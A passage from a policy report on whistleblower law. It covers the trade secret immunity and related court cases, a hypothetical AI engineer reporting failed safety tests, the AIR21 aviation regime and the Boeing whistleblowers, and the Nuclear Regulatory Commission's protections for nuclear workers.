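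An employee first won under the act's immunity in March 2018, in the Pennsylvania case *Christian v. Lannett* (*Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity*, 2018). Christian had sued Lannett, a drug company, for discrimination. She had kept her work laptop after losing her job and gave her lawyer more than 22,000 pages from it, which she later produced in the lawsuit. Lannett responded with a trade secret claim, which the judge dismissed. The ruling treated a discrimination claim as a report of a suspected violation of law, so the immunity is not limited to fraud or crimes. But because Christian had taken the documents before the act existed, the case did not settle whether the immunity also covers how an employee obtains a secret.

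The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio addressed that question in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021). Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, which did outside audit work for the energy company FirstEnergy. In 2020, prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a scandal that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded 57 files from a shared workspace, allegedly after Clearsulting had fired him, and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. FirstEnergy and Clearsulting sued him.

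Judge J. Philip Calabrese dismissed the trade secret claims without waiting for evidence. The companies had argued that Pircio might have had other motives. Calabrese called this speculation, and added that even impure motives would not matter when the complaint described no disclosure to anyone but the lawyer and the government. It helped Pircio that the companies had attached to their complaint an email in which his lawyer said there had been no other disclosure. A whistleblower's lawyer can help the client in the same way by telling the employer early, in writing, who has received the documents.

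The companies also argued that the immunity covers disclosing a secret but not acquiring it. Calabrese replied that acquiring a secret violates the act only if someone uses "improper means", which the act defines to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage, but the list does not mention exceeding one's permitted access. He thought it would be nonsensical to protect a whistleblower for handing over a document but not for obtaining it. His reasoning largely resolves the concern that the unlawful-access clause would cancel the immunity. However, the definition starts with "includes", so another judge could decide the list is incomplete, and one district court's ruling does not bind others.

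The immunity also does not cover other uses of the same secret. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), which Calabrese discusses, a Utah court protected the disclosure of documents to a lawyer and the Justice Department, but not the alleged use of the same information to win patients from a competitor and encourage malpractice suits. An AI employee who reports her company's training methods to the government and then uses them at a rival would be liable for using them there.

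### Whether a company can sue on the contract instead

The immunity covers liability under "trade secret law", but a suit for breaking an NDA is a contract claim. On a literal reading, a company could lose its trade secret claim and still win contract damages for the same report. Menell clearly intended otherwise, since he wrote in 2016 that the exception should assure people that they do not violate an NDA by consulting a lawyer about reporting to the government. The notice requirement supports his view, because Congress would have had little reason to make employers describe the immunity in contracts that could defeat it. But the immunity provision itself does not mention contract claims.

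Calabrese's ruling gives employees some support. He dismissed Clearsulting's contract claim except for breaches unrelated to the trade secrets act or a federal computer-crime law. But he left the remaining state-law claims open, so the companies could bring them again in state court.

An employee whom the immunity does not protect has to argue that enforcing the contract would violate public policy. The result often depends on who received the information. Joshua Callington inspected workplaces for UL, a company that audits its customers' suppliers for labour abuses. In December 2023, he was a named source in a New York Times article on auditors' failure to detect migrant child labour. UL fired and sued him after finding that he had moved more than 76,000 documents to his own storage accounts and given an unknown number to the newspaper.

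In August 2025 Judge Andrea Wood, in Illinois, refused to dismiss UL's claims, as Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) reports. She agreed that Callington had spoken on a matter of public interest. She also agreed that whistleblowers may have some protection from contract claims when they report to an appropriate government authority, but she found no such protection for giving confidential documents to the press. The ruling did not decide whether UL would win, but an AI employee who gives internal documents to a reporter can expect a court to respond similarly.

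Other employees have also had little success. *Second Shot at Anti-SLAPP Motion Fails in Trade Secrets Dispute* (2017) reports that a federal court rejected a former beer company employee's public-policy argument and claim to whistleblower immunity. In Texas, an employer sued a worker for breaching confidentiality terms, and he responded with a retaliation claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The court ruled against his claim in August 2024, according to Proskauer. None of these cases involved AI, but the contracts resemble those that AI companies use.

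### Taking documents

An employer that cannot sue a whistleblower for disclosing trade secrets may still sue her for taking the material she needs as evidence. One common claim is conversion, which means wrongfully keeping someone else's property. In the Unum case, the judge thought the company was likely to win on this ground. Another claim relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In *Bodor*, the judge declined to dismiss such a claim and doubted that the hacking law counts as a "trade secret law" covered by the immunity. Troutman's *How Safe Is That Harbor* (2019), written for companies, draws on both cases to advise trade secret owners to sue quickly, before the employee can present her own facts in court. The hacking claim has been weaker since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to open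 a file does not break that law merely by opening it for a forbidden purpose.

Federal appeals courts had already developed tests of whether taking documents was reasonable. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), an employee had given confidential claim files to the lawyers handling a pay discrimination suit against her employer. The Sixth Circuit weighed six considerations:

- how she obtained the documents;
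- who received them;
- how sensitive they were, and how relevant to her complaint;
- why she handed them over;
- what the employer's privacy policy covered;
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Niswander had acquired the files innocently, in the course of her work, but she lost her case because they had nothing to do with unequal pay.

In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), Mary Cafasso suspected her employer of defrauding the government and copied almost 11 gigabytes of its files shortly before she left. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, saw some merit in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers who take documents, but refused to apply one to her because she had copied so much material indiscriminately. It upheld the company's contract claim. An employee who wanted the exception would have to explain why she reasonably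 needed the particular documents she took. This rule is harsh for someone who has an hour before she loses access and no lawyer to tell her which documents matter.

A more careful employee may still spend years in litigation. Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at the online bank BofI, copied documents and reported his concerns to regulators. After he sued for retaliation in 2015, the bank sued him over the documents. In 2017 a federal judge in San Diego allowed his public-policy defence to proceed because he might be able to show that he had acted reasonably. A jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2022. His reports predated the 2016 immunity, which might have ended a trade secret claim sooner but would not clearly have blocked claims over taking the documents.

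Reading a document at work is much safer than downloading it. In *Stimlabs v. Griffiths*, which did not involve a whistleblower, a medical company accused its former chief scientific officer of downloading thousands of files when the company wanted to negotiate her departure. The judge refused an emergency order because the company had no evidence that she had opened the files for anything except her job. But LexBlog reports that in March 2025 the court let the claims proceed, after the company added details about the secrets and the policies she had allegedly violated.

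### A test report, a design document and a copy of the weights

Suppose the engineer's company has told customers that its new model passed its safety tests, and she suspects this is illegal deception. Her job gives her access to the report of the failed tests, a document explaining the model's design and training, and the model weights.

| Material | Her lawyer, in confidence | A US government official, in confidence | An outside evaluator or the press, without the company's consent |
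|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | Immunity probably applies | Immunity probably applies | No immunity |
| System-design document | Immunity probably applies to the pages that bear on the deception | The same pages, preferably through the lawyer | No immunity |
| Model weights | She should not copy them | She should describe them and not hand them over | No immunity, and possibly a crime |

The test report is the safest of the three to use because it directly contradicts the company's public claim, it is short, and she had a good reason to read it. She should show it to a lawyer first, since that conversation is separately protected and the lawyer can judge which law the company may have broken. She can also give an official the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards, because the immunity covers real trade secrets as long as the official receives them in confidence.

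Most of the design document would help a competitor but contain no information about the failed tests. Under the reasoning in *Cafasso*, the employee would struggle to justify taking all of it. A few pages might still be relevant, for instance if they show that the company removed a safeguard before release. Her lawyer could give the official those pages and identify the full document, so that investigators can demand it from the company.

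The immunity doesn't exclude model weights, so giving them to an official in confidence might technically qualify, but it would be a very bad idea. The weights add little to the test report as evidence, and an investigator can ask the company for access to the model. Copying them also creates the danger that companies warn about, because a foreign intelligence service could break into a home computer far more easily than a company's servers. The theft provisions in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter carry up to 10 years in prison for copying a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing that this will harm the owner. The maximum is 15 years if the person intends or knows that the copying will benefit a foreign government. An honest whistleblower would lack the required intent, but she might have to convince a prosecutor of that. If she is concerned that the company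 guards the weights badly, she can report the weakness without copying them.

If the company had made no false claim and broken no other law, she would have no immunity for disclosing a trade secret from any of these files. She could still warn an official in general terms without revealing a trade secret, but her NDA might forbid even that.

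## Aviation: the AIR21 law and the Boeing whistleblowers

An aviation worker who reports a danger can usually name a rule that her employer broke, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates in detail how companies design, build, inspect and repair aircraft. AIR21, a federal law of 2000, forbids airlines to punish staff for such reports. Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act borrows much of AIR21's procedure. However, AIR21 has produced few rulings in employees' favour, and the best-known complaint under it went on for more than seven years without a verdict.

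### How a complaint works

OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* reproduces the current text of the whistleblower section, 49 U.S.C. 42121. The section protects employees who tell their employer or the federal government about an actual or alleged violation of an FAA rule or another federal law on aviation safety. It also protects employees who are about to do so, if the employer knows, and those who testify or help in a proceeding. An employee who deliberately breaks a safety rule without instructions from the company loses the protection.

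AIR21's whistleblower section does not separately protect warnings about dangers that break no rule. This gap matters less in aviation than it would in AI.

Suppose an airline mechanic reports that a colleague signed off an inspection that nobody carried out. Three weeks later the airline fires her, giving lateness as the reason. The FAA looks into the inspection, but it tells workers that complaints about dismissal go to OSHA, the Labor Department agency that handles retaliation cases. She has 90 days to file. OSHA notifies the airline and the FAA, hears the airline's side, and is supposed to decide within 60 days whether there is reasonable cause to believe her.

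To get an investigation, the mechanic must make a plausible initial case that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. It would help that her manager knew of the report and fired her soon afterwards. To win, she must prove that the report contributed, but it need not have been the main reason. The airline can still defeat her claim by showing with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. This is a heavier burden than the usual one in civil cases, where the more probable account wins. The airline might meet it with records showing that it had fired other mechanics for the same attendance problems. If it had tolerated her lateness for years until she reported the inspection, it would probably fail.

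If OSHA sides with the mechanic, it orders the airline to reinstate her with back pay and compensate her for other harm. Either side then has 30 days to request a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge. The losing side can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal appeals court. If OSHA finds that a complaint was frivolous or made in bad faith, the employee may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

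The law requires the airline to reinstate the mechanic while it contests OSHA's first, preliminary order. But the clauses that let her or the Labor Department enforce an order in court mention only final orders, so an airline that ignores the preliminary one may be able to keep her out of work until the litigation ends. Whistleblower Network News reports that advocates blame this loophole, along with understaffing, for the hardship that long cases cause.

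The U.S. Code's *Protection of employees providing air safety information* (2001) originally applied only to an "air carrier or contractor or subcontractor of an air carrier". An engineer at Boeing, which sells aircraft to airlines, could not be sure that the law covered her. In December 2020, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act extended the law to companies that hold FAA certificates to make aircraft, and to their contractors and suppliers.

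### What happens to the complaints

OSHA opened about 70 AIR21 cases a year between fiscal years 2018 and 2023. It counts a complaint as upheld when it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated.

| Fiscal year | Cases opened | Outcomes | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 88 | 101 | 4 | 16 | 73 | 8 |
| 2019 | 80 | 84 | 1 | 15 | 50 | 18 |
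| 2020 | 67 | 83 | 1 | 19 | 54 | 9 |
| 2021 | 57 | 78 | 2 | 12 | 56 | 8 |
| 2022 | 61 | 72 | 3 | 10 | 54 | 5 |
| 2023 | 64 | 66 | 2 | 9 | 43 | 12 |
| Total | 417 | 484 | 13 | 81 | 330 | 60 |

OSHA dismissed 68% of the complaints and upheld fewer than 3%. Another 17% were settled and 12% were withdrawn. Employees therefore won or settled 19% of cases, close to the share under Sarbanes-Oxley but below the 25% for all the statutes OSHA enforces. OSHA's *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21* shows that the share was higher earlier, at 31% in fiscal year 2016, with 8 upheld complaints and 28 settlements among 118 AIR21 outcomes.

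These shares do not measure how many employers retaliated. Some dismissed complaints had no merit, while others may have failed because the employee missed the deadline or could not get the evidence. Employers also have a reason to settle the strongest cases before OSHA rules on them, which lowers the number upheld. Complaints did not surge after the law was extended to manufacturers in 2020, so this record gives little support to companies' fears of a flood of claims.

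The figures also leave out appeals, which can take years. A Labor Department judge received a complaint from Karlene Petitt, a Delta pilot, in August 2018 and ruled for her in December 2020. According to a 2022 order from the U.S. Department of Labor, the judge also told Delta to display the decision at work and email it to certain employees. Delta appealed, and the review board did not close the case until September 2022. In another case, an employee alleged that a private jet company had fired him after he emailed managers a list of safety complaints. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*, the board was still ruling on his back pay and interest on December 31, 2024.

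In the late 2000s, GAO examined the delays and blamed growing caseloads, complicated cases and requests for more time from the parties' lawyers. Staffing has since become a problem too. OSHA's whistleblower staff shrank from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an article by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that represents employers. OSHA opened 3,352 cases under all its statutes in 2025, about a tenth more than the recent average. The Labor Department's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would move AIR21 and most of the other statutes to a new civil rights office, along with 38 of the 114 staff.

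### Warnings before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by the committee's Democratic staff, draws on interviews with three whistleblowers from Boeing, three from the FAA and one from the engine maker GE Aviation.

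Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing flight-deck engineer, wanted the MAX to have a system that detects false airspeed and sensor data, as the 787 did. He resigned in 2015 in protest at the design. He says a manager had told him that people would have to die before Boeing changed anything, though his word is the only evidence of that conversation. He criticized MCAS in an ethics complaint only after the crashes. But nobody now disputes that MCAS relied on one sensor, and Boeing has since changed it to compare two.

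Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, described exhausted workers, a backlog of unfinished aircraft and constant pressure to stay on schedule. He thought these conditions could have led to electrical faults, and he counted 13 other safety incidents involving new MAX aircraft. His account is a reason to inspect the factory, but it does not show that manufacturing mistakes caused either crash.

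The best-confirmed Boeing report in the committee's collection concerned the 787, not the MAX. In 2008 Martin Bickeboeller, a senior engineer, discovered that suppliers' records for 787 wing parts did not match Boeing's engineering records. He complained internally in 2009, and Boeing took him off the programme before the FAA certified the aircraft's production in 2011. He complained again in 2014, and the FAA investigated, confirmed the complaint and required corrections. In October 2021 he complained to the FAA again, about repeated violations. By then Boeing had stopped delivering 787s because of manufacturing defects, and a supplier he had named had used the wrong titanium alloy in fittings on more than 450 aircraft.

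The FAA did not always listen to its own experts either. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the committee that managers overruled an agency specialist who wanted a steel enclosure, vented to the outside, around the 787's lithium-ion battery. After batteries caught fire, the FAA grounded the aircraft and required much the same enclosure. Part of the problem was that the FAA had delegated much of its work to the industry. About 1,500 Boeing employees approved designs on the agency's behalf, and the FAA office that supervised them had 25 engineers and technical managers. When the FAA surveyed some of these employees in 2021, 35% of respondents raised concerns about undue influence.

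Richard Kucera did similar work at GE Aviation. He found between 20 and 30 discrepancies in a new engine, and said his supervisor then threatened to fire him. In a written "coaching plan", GE also mentioned dismissal but described the issue as poor performance. The contributing-factor test exists for disputes like this, where the employee's safety work and the employer's complaint about his performance concern the same events.

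Boeing told Flying's *Senate Committee's 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing* that it encourages staff to speak up and protects them against retaliation.

### John Barnett's seven years

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years. From 2010, he was a quality manager at its 787 factory in South Carolina. Barnett's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed in the retaliation case, alleges that titanium slivers up to three inches long fell onto wiring, faulty parts disappeared without a record, and mechanics approved their own work. He said managers refused to clean up the slivers because removing the ceiling panels would cost too much.

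According to the pleading, his 2014 performance review criticised him for reporting violations by email rather than face to face, and a corrective plan then required him to stop using email to "argue or stress a point or quality requirement". If the quotations are accurate, they are unusually direct evidence that his reports contributed to his poor ratings, since few employers put such criticism in writing. He also said that Boeing blocked him from several jobs elsewhere in the company, and that his name was on a list of 49 quality managers "to get rid of".

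Barnett complained to OSHA on 16 January 2017 and retired that March, citing stress. The 90-day limit covered only acts since October 2016, and much of what he described was older. His lawyers therefore argued that the separate acts formed one hostile work environment, which had continued into the 90-day period. In May 2022, a judge accepted that the complaint "adequately alleges" such a pattern, Fortune (2024) reported. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the allegations were true.

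OSHA is supposed to finish an AIR21 investigation within 60 days, but it took almost four years over Barnett's. In November 2020 it found no reasonable cause to believe that Boeing had broken the law, according to WeMoral's *John Barnett*. Barnett objected, which sent the case to a judge. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Troubled by Death of Boeing Whistleblower, KKC Compiles Case's Legal Docket* (2024) lists the orders that followed, covering extensions that Barnett's own lawyers requested, a pause that both sides wanted, a change of judge and several disputes over evidence. Barnett had to wait because AIR21, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley and some other laws, does not let an employee move a delayed complaint to a federal court.

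In March 2024, three months before the planned trial, Barnett died of a gunshot wound while in Charleston to give testimony. The county coroner ruled his death a suicide, according to Michigan Public (2025). His family sued Boeing for wrongful death in 2025. Boeing settled that suit for at least $50,000 and also settled the retaliation claim on undisclosed terms, according to Citizen Digital's *Boeing settles lawsuit on wrongful death claim related to deceased whistleblower*. Boeing had denied retaliating, and no judge decided whether it had.

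Some of Barnett's safety claims have firmer support. An FAA review in 2017 found that the factory had lost track of at least 53 faulty parts. Boeing told the BBC in 2019 that it had found some defective emergency oxygen bottles from a supplier and removed them from production. Barnett made a broader claim in his pleading, that a quarter of the bottles on 787s in service would not work, based on a test in which 75 of 300 failed. But the tested bottles were in an area where Boeing separates out faulty parts, so they were probably worse than the ones on aircraft.

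### Sam Salehpour and the gaps in the 787

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that the company had taken shortcuts when joining sections of the 787's fuselage. Boeing's specification requires workers to fill any gap wider than 0.005 inches with a thin piece of material called a shim. They are supposed to press the parts together only lightly when measuring the gap, because strong pressure can hide a gap and deform the parts. In *Written Testimony of Sam Salehpour* (2024), he said that Boeing used far too much force, and that in its own data on 28 aircraft, up to 98.7% of the oversized gaps at certain joints had no shims.

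Salehpour believed the problem affected more than 1,000 aircraft and could make the joints wear out early. He cited a Boeing researcher's presentation that put the safe life of an affected aircraft at 11,800 flights instead of 53,400. He also said Boeing had moved him to the 777 programme against his will in 2022 and a supervisor had threatened him with violence. According to The Chronicle, he rejected Boeing's public reassurances about the aircraft from two days earlier. The internal documents he gave the senators support his claim that he had raised the issue for years, but they do not establish that the aircraft are unsafe. A joint with a small gap may still be strong enough, and his figure for the whole fleet is extrapolated from data on 28 aircraft.

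The FAA met Salehpour on 5 April 2024 and confirmed that it was investigating, according to WSB-TV. The most detailed findings published that year concern a different aircraft, the 737 MAX. After a panel blew out of one in flight in January 2024, about 35 FAA staff spent six weeks auditing Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing had about 48 hours' notice instead of the usual week or two. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) reports that the FAA alleged 97 violations by Boeing, including poor control of scrap parts, which resembles one of Barnett's complaints.

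The audit supports what whistleblowers had said about Boeing's quality control in general, but it did not test the gaps in the 787, and it ended two months before Salehpour testified. Boeing's own staff survey of May 2024 also fits the whistleblowers' accounts, since only 47% of about 2,100 manufacturing workers responded favourably to a statement that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards. Michigan Public reports that Dave Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, acknowledged to Congress in June 2024 that the company had fired people for retaliating against whistleblowers. This confirms that there was retaliation at Boeing, but not that Salehpour or Barnett faced it.

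### Confidential reports to NASA

Aviation also has a reporting channel for people who may have made the mistake they are reporting. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood the approach instructions. Another airline's crew had made the same error weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but only that airline's pilots had heard about it. The FAA started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over the programme, which became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

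Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. On the paper form, the reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip. Analysts read the report and call the reporter if anything is unclear. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. Before a report enters the public database, they remove the names of people and companies, along with other identifying details. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or another organisation that can fix it.

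FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes, which the programme does not cover. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the person filed a report within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found another violation by the same person in the previous five years. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude therefore has a strong personal reason to report it.

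NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million since 1976. OSHA opens about 70 AIR21 cases a year. The annual figures are not directly comparable because most reports to NASA describe mistakes and confusing procedures, and few accuse an employer of wrongdoing.

NASA cannot order a repair, investigate a manufacturer or give anyone her job back. It does not verify most reports, and because people choose whether to file, the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs. Once NASA has removed the reporter's identity, an investigator cannot go back to her for evidence. The leniency binds only the FAA, so an employee whose company works out that she filed a report would still need AIR21's protection. The system would also have suited Barnett poorly, because the details needed to check his allegations would have identified his factory and probably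 him.

### Manufacturers' secrets

AIR21 contains no clause on trade secrets, and aviation has mostly not needed one because the FAA is already entitled to the information. A manufacturer has to show the FAA its designs, test results and production records to get and keep its certificates. An employee who gives the agency an inspection record is therefore usually handing over something it could have demanded. Public records law also lets the FAA withhold trade secrets from competitors who request them.

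The 2016 trade secret immunity also suits aviation, because nearly all reports protected by AIR21 concern a suspected violation of law. AI employees are worse off, not least because no American regulator has similar access to developers' data.

Retaliation cases can also expose secrets. Judges can prevent this with a protective order, the usual way to restrict who sees confidential documents during a lawsuit, and the judge in Barnett's case issued one in April 2021. Boeing brought a counterclaim against Barnett for breach of contract, which the judge dismissed in November 2022.

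AIR21 covers information given to the "Federal Government", a phrase broad enough to include Congress. But the trade secret immunity requires that the disclosure be made in confidence, so it more clearly covers documents an employee passes privately to Senate staff than figures he reads out at a public hearing.

Employees who go to the press have neither protection. In 2002, Gerald Eastman, a Boeing quality inspector, sent the FAA a 400-page complaint about inspections, according to HKM's *Employee Who Took Company Documents Charged With Computer Trespass*. In 2003, Boeing began to investigate how internal documents had reached a reporter, and Eastman later stood trial on 16 felony counts of computer trespass. The documents covered production rates, where Boeing would build the 787 and how much labour that would need. A complaint about missed inspections would hardly require these commercial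 plans.

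## Nuclear power: a regulator that punishes retaliation itself

When a nuclear plant fires a worker for reporting a danger, the Labor Department can order the company to rehire and compensate her, as it can in aviation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, can also punish the company, whatever the Labor Department decides about her claim. The NRC can take reports that contain trade secrets, security plans or classified material, so the industry is a good test of whether secrecy and whistleblowing can coexist.

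### What each agency can do

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, added in 1978, protects nuclear workers. *Employee protection*, the section's text in the U.S. Code, covers a worker who tells her employer about an alleged violation of the main nuclear safety statutes, or who refuses to take part in an illegal practice after pointing it out. It also covers workers who testify to Congress or help with proceedings to enforce the law. The same protection applies to contractors' staff and, since 2005, to the NRC's own employees.

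The Labor Department procedure is much like the one for airline staff, with the same contributing-factor test, but a nuclear worker has 180 days to complain instead of 90. If the department has not reached a final decision within a year, she can usually take the case to federal court, which John Barnett could not do.

The NRC separately enforces its own regulation, 10 CFR 50.7 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Employee protection*, 2011), which forbids reactor operators, licence applicants and their contractors to retaliate against workers for activities that section 211 protects. If they do, the NRC can fine them or deny, suspend or revoke the licence. The maximum fine in 2026 is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). The NRC can also ban individual managers from the industry, but it cannot give a worker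 her job back.

NRC rules also prohibit employment contracts and settlements that discourage people from reporting to the agency. Under the agency's internal procedure, *Management of Allegations* (2024), NRC lawyers check settlements of retaliation claims for such terms. A nuclear operator that used exit papers like OpenAI's would therefore have risked a penalty from its safety regulator.

Section 211 also separates the safety issue from the employment dispute. The NRC may not delay action on a serious hazard because the worker has a complaint pending. If the Labor Department finds no retaliation, the NRC may not treat that finding as evidence that the plant is safe.

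### From the first call to the closing letter

Suppose a control-room operator discovers that her supervisor has been recording passes for an emergency pump that keeps failing its tests. The NRC prefers that she tell her employer first but does not require it. She can speak to any NRC employee, including the inspectors stationed at her plant, or call a hotline. The agency accepts every concern within its jurisdiction, however minor, but does not accept information off the record. She can withhold her name, though the person who answers the hotline may note her number from caller ID.

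If the danger is urgent, the NRC contacts the company at once. Otherwise, a review board decides how much work the report deserves. It can send an inspector, refer possible deliberate wrongdoing to the agency's criminal investigators, or ask the company to look into the pump and report back. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* justifies this last option by saying that the company has the records and staff to answer quickly. Before asking the company, the NRC removes the operator's name and tries to find out whether she objects. But if only four people work with that pump, her supervisor may guess who called, and may also help write the company's answer.

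The NRC shares her name internally only with staff who need it. Inspection reports describe the pump without mentioning that anyone complained, and the agency normally won't confirm or deny to the company that she is a source. It may still have to identify her to comply with a court order, pursue a wrongdoing investigation or deal with an urgent danger. If she alleges retaliation, the NRC always tells the employer who she is, as OSHA does.

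When the review ends, she gets a letter explaining what the agency did and whether it confirmed her concern. In 2002 the NRC set a goal of closing 90% of ordinary technical cases within 180 days and all of them within 360. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, people who report concerns get an update every 180 days if their cases take longer.

If a worker's claim of retaliation makes a plausible initial case, the NRC offers her mediation with her employer as an alternative to an investigation. If they settle, the agency drops the matter. This may suit a worker who wants money and a quick end to the dispute, but it also lets a company avoid a possible penalty by paying her.

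### How many reports hold up

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and between 170 and 270 in each year since 2020, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. One allegation can contain several concerns. Over those five years the agency substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear material, such as hospitals and fuel plants. The share for reactors fell to 18% in 2024. Unsubstantiated concerns may still have been true. An anonymous complaint about the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, for instance, was too vague to evaluate.

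Retaliation claims do worse. Only 41% of those from reactors in 2024 made a plausible initial case. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any retaliation concern raised in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* counts 23 new retaliation investigations in fiscal year 2025, up from 11 in 2021. *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that represents plant operators, points out that this is still well below the average of 40 a year in the four years before the pandemic. It also notes that the investigators stopped publishing how many allegations they substantiate. Outsiders can therefore no longer tell how often the NRC finds that a company retaliated.

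Fines are also small. In 2025, the NRC proposed a total of $203,400 in fines for violations of every kind, none of it against a reactor operator, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

A sudden rise in reports at one plant can also reveal a problem with its management. The typical reactor site produced three allegations from its own workforce in 2024, but Saint Lucie in Florida produced 20, up from four. NRC staff interviewed about 75 people in its operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns with their superiors. The NRC reached this conclusion without upholding any of the individual retaliation claims from the plant that year. A follow-up inspection in March 2025 found no new problems.

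### George Galatis and the Millstone shutdown

In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, discovered that the company was breaking the rules for refuelling the oldest of its three reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut. During refuelling, operators move used fuel into a deep pool of water that keeps it cool. The plant's safety analysis assumed that they would normally move a third of the fuel at a time, and wait 250 hours after shutting the reactor down. For years they had moved all of it, sometimes after only 65 hours. If the pool's cooling had failed, the extra heat could have boiled the water. The shortcut saved money because the company had to buy replacement electricity for every day the reactor was closed.

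For well over a year, Galatis's managers denied there was a safety problem, and he complained of harassment. When he went to the NRC, he learned that its staff had known about the practice for years without stopping it. The agency's inspector general later criticised them for this. In August 1995 Galatis and a small activist group petitioned the NRC to suspend the reactor's licence. By then the company had asked for a licence change that would make the practice legal, and the NRC granted it that November.

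The petition nevertheless led to a much wider inquiry. The reactor had just closed for refuelling, and the NRC told the company to confirm under oath that the plant matched its licence before restarting it. Further checks revealed many other discrepancies. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were out of service. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the reactor that Galatis had reported never ran again.

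In December 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million, then a record, for safety violations. In 1999 Northeast Utilities companies pleaded guilty to 25 federal felonies, including making false statements to the NRC about operator training, and agreed to pay $10 million. The shutdown cost more than $1 billion. Galatis's career at the company still did not recover, and he left.

In May 1996 the NRC issued a policy statement on the freedom of nuclear workers to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. It asks operators to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which staff readily report problems to their managers or to the agency. The policy grew partly out of a review that the NRC had completed in January 1994, so Galatis was not its only cause. The statement is guidance, not a binding rule, but in October 1996 the NRC ordered Millstone's operator to draw up a plan for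 handling employees' concerns and to pay for independent oversight of it. The reactors could not restart until the agency was satisfied.

The case is often described as a success for whistleblowing, and it eventually became one after Galatis made the issue public. He had already raised it with his employer and the regulator, but neither had acted. He could go public fairly safely because the rules for cooling fuel were not secret.

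### Two managers at the Tennessee Valley Authority

The NRC later used its power against retaliation directly. In August 2020 it found that two senior managers at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, had deliberately retaliated against two employees who had complained about unsafe conditions, including a workplace where people were afraid to report nuclear safety problems. The managers put the employees on leave, had them investigated and then dismissed them.

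Bernabei & Kabat (2020), the law firm that represented both employees, reported that the NRC set a penalty of just over $606,000 for TVA. The agency also banned one of the managers, Joseph Shea, from NRC-licensed work for five years and demanded a response from the other, Erin Henderson, before deciding what to do about her. TVA and Shea could challenge these initial decisions in a hearing.

The ban was probably more frightening than the $606,000 fine, which a large utility can absorb, because it threatened a career that a manager could not easily replace. According to the law firm, TVA's own lawyers had conducted the investigations to find grounds for dismissal. The firm also said that the NRC had not fined TVA for retaliation in nearly two decades. A company considering retaliation in 2018 might have concluded that it would go unpunished.

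### How secret material reaches the NRC

Nuclear companies have at least as much information to protect as AI companies. Some of it is proprietary, such as the design of a fuel assembly. When a company gives the NRC proprietary information, it can ask the agency to withhold it from the public, and it usually supplies a second version with the sensitive parts removed. A competitor who requests the file gets only the redacted version.

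Safeguards information describes how a plant is protected against attack or theft, such as where its guards stand and which alarms they rely on. It is not classified, but the law restricts who may see it. Some other material, including parts of uranium enrichment technology, is classified, and only people with a security clearance may handle it.

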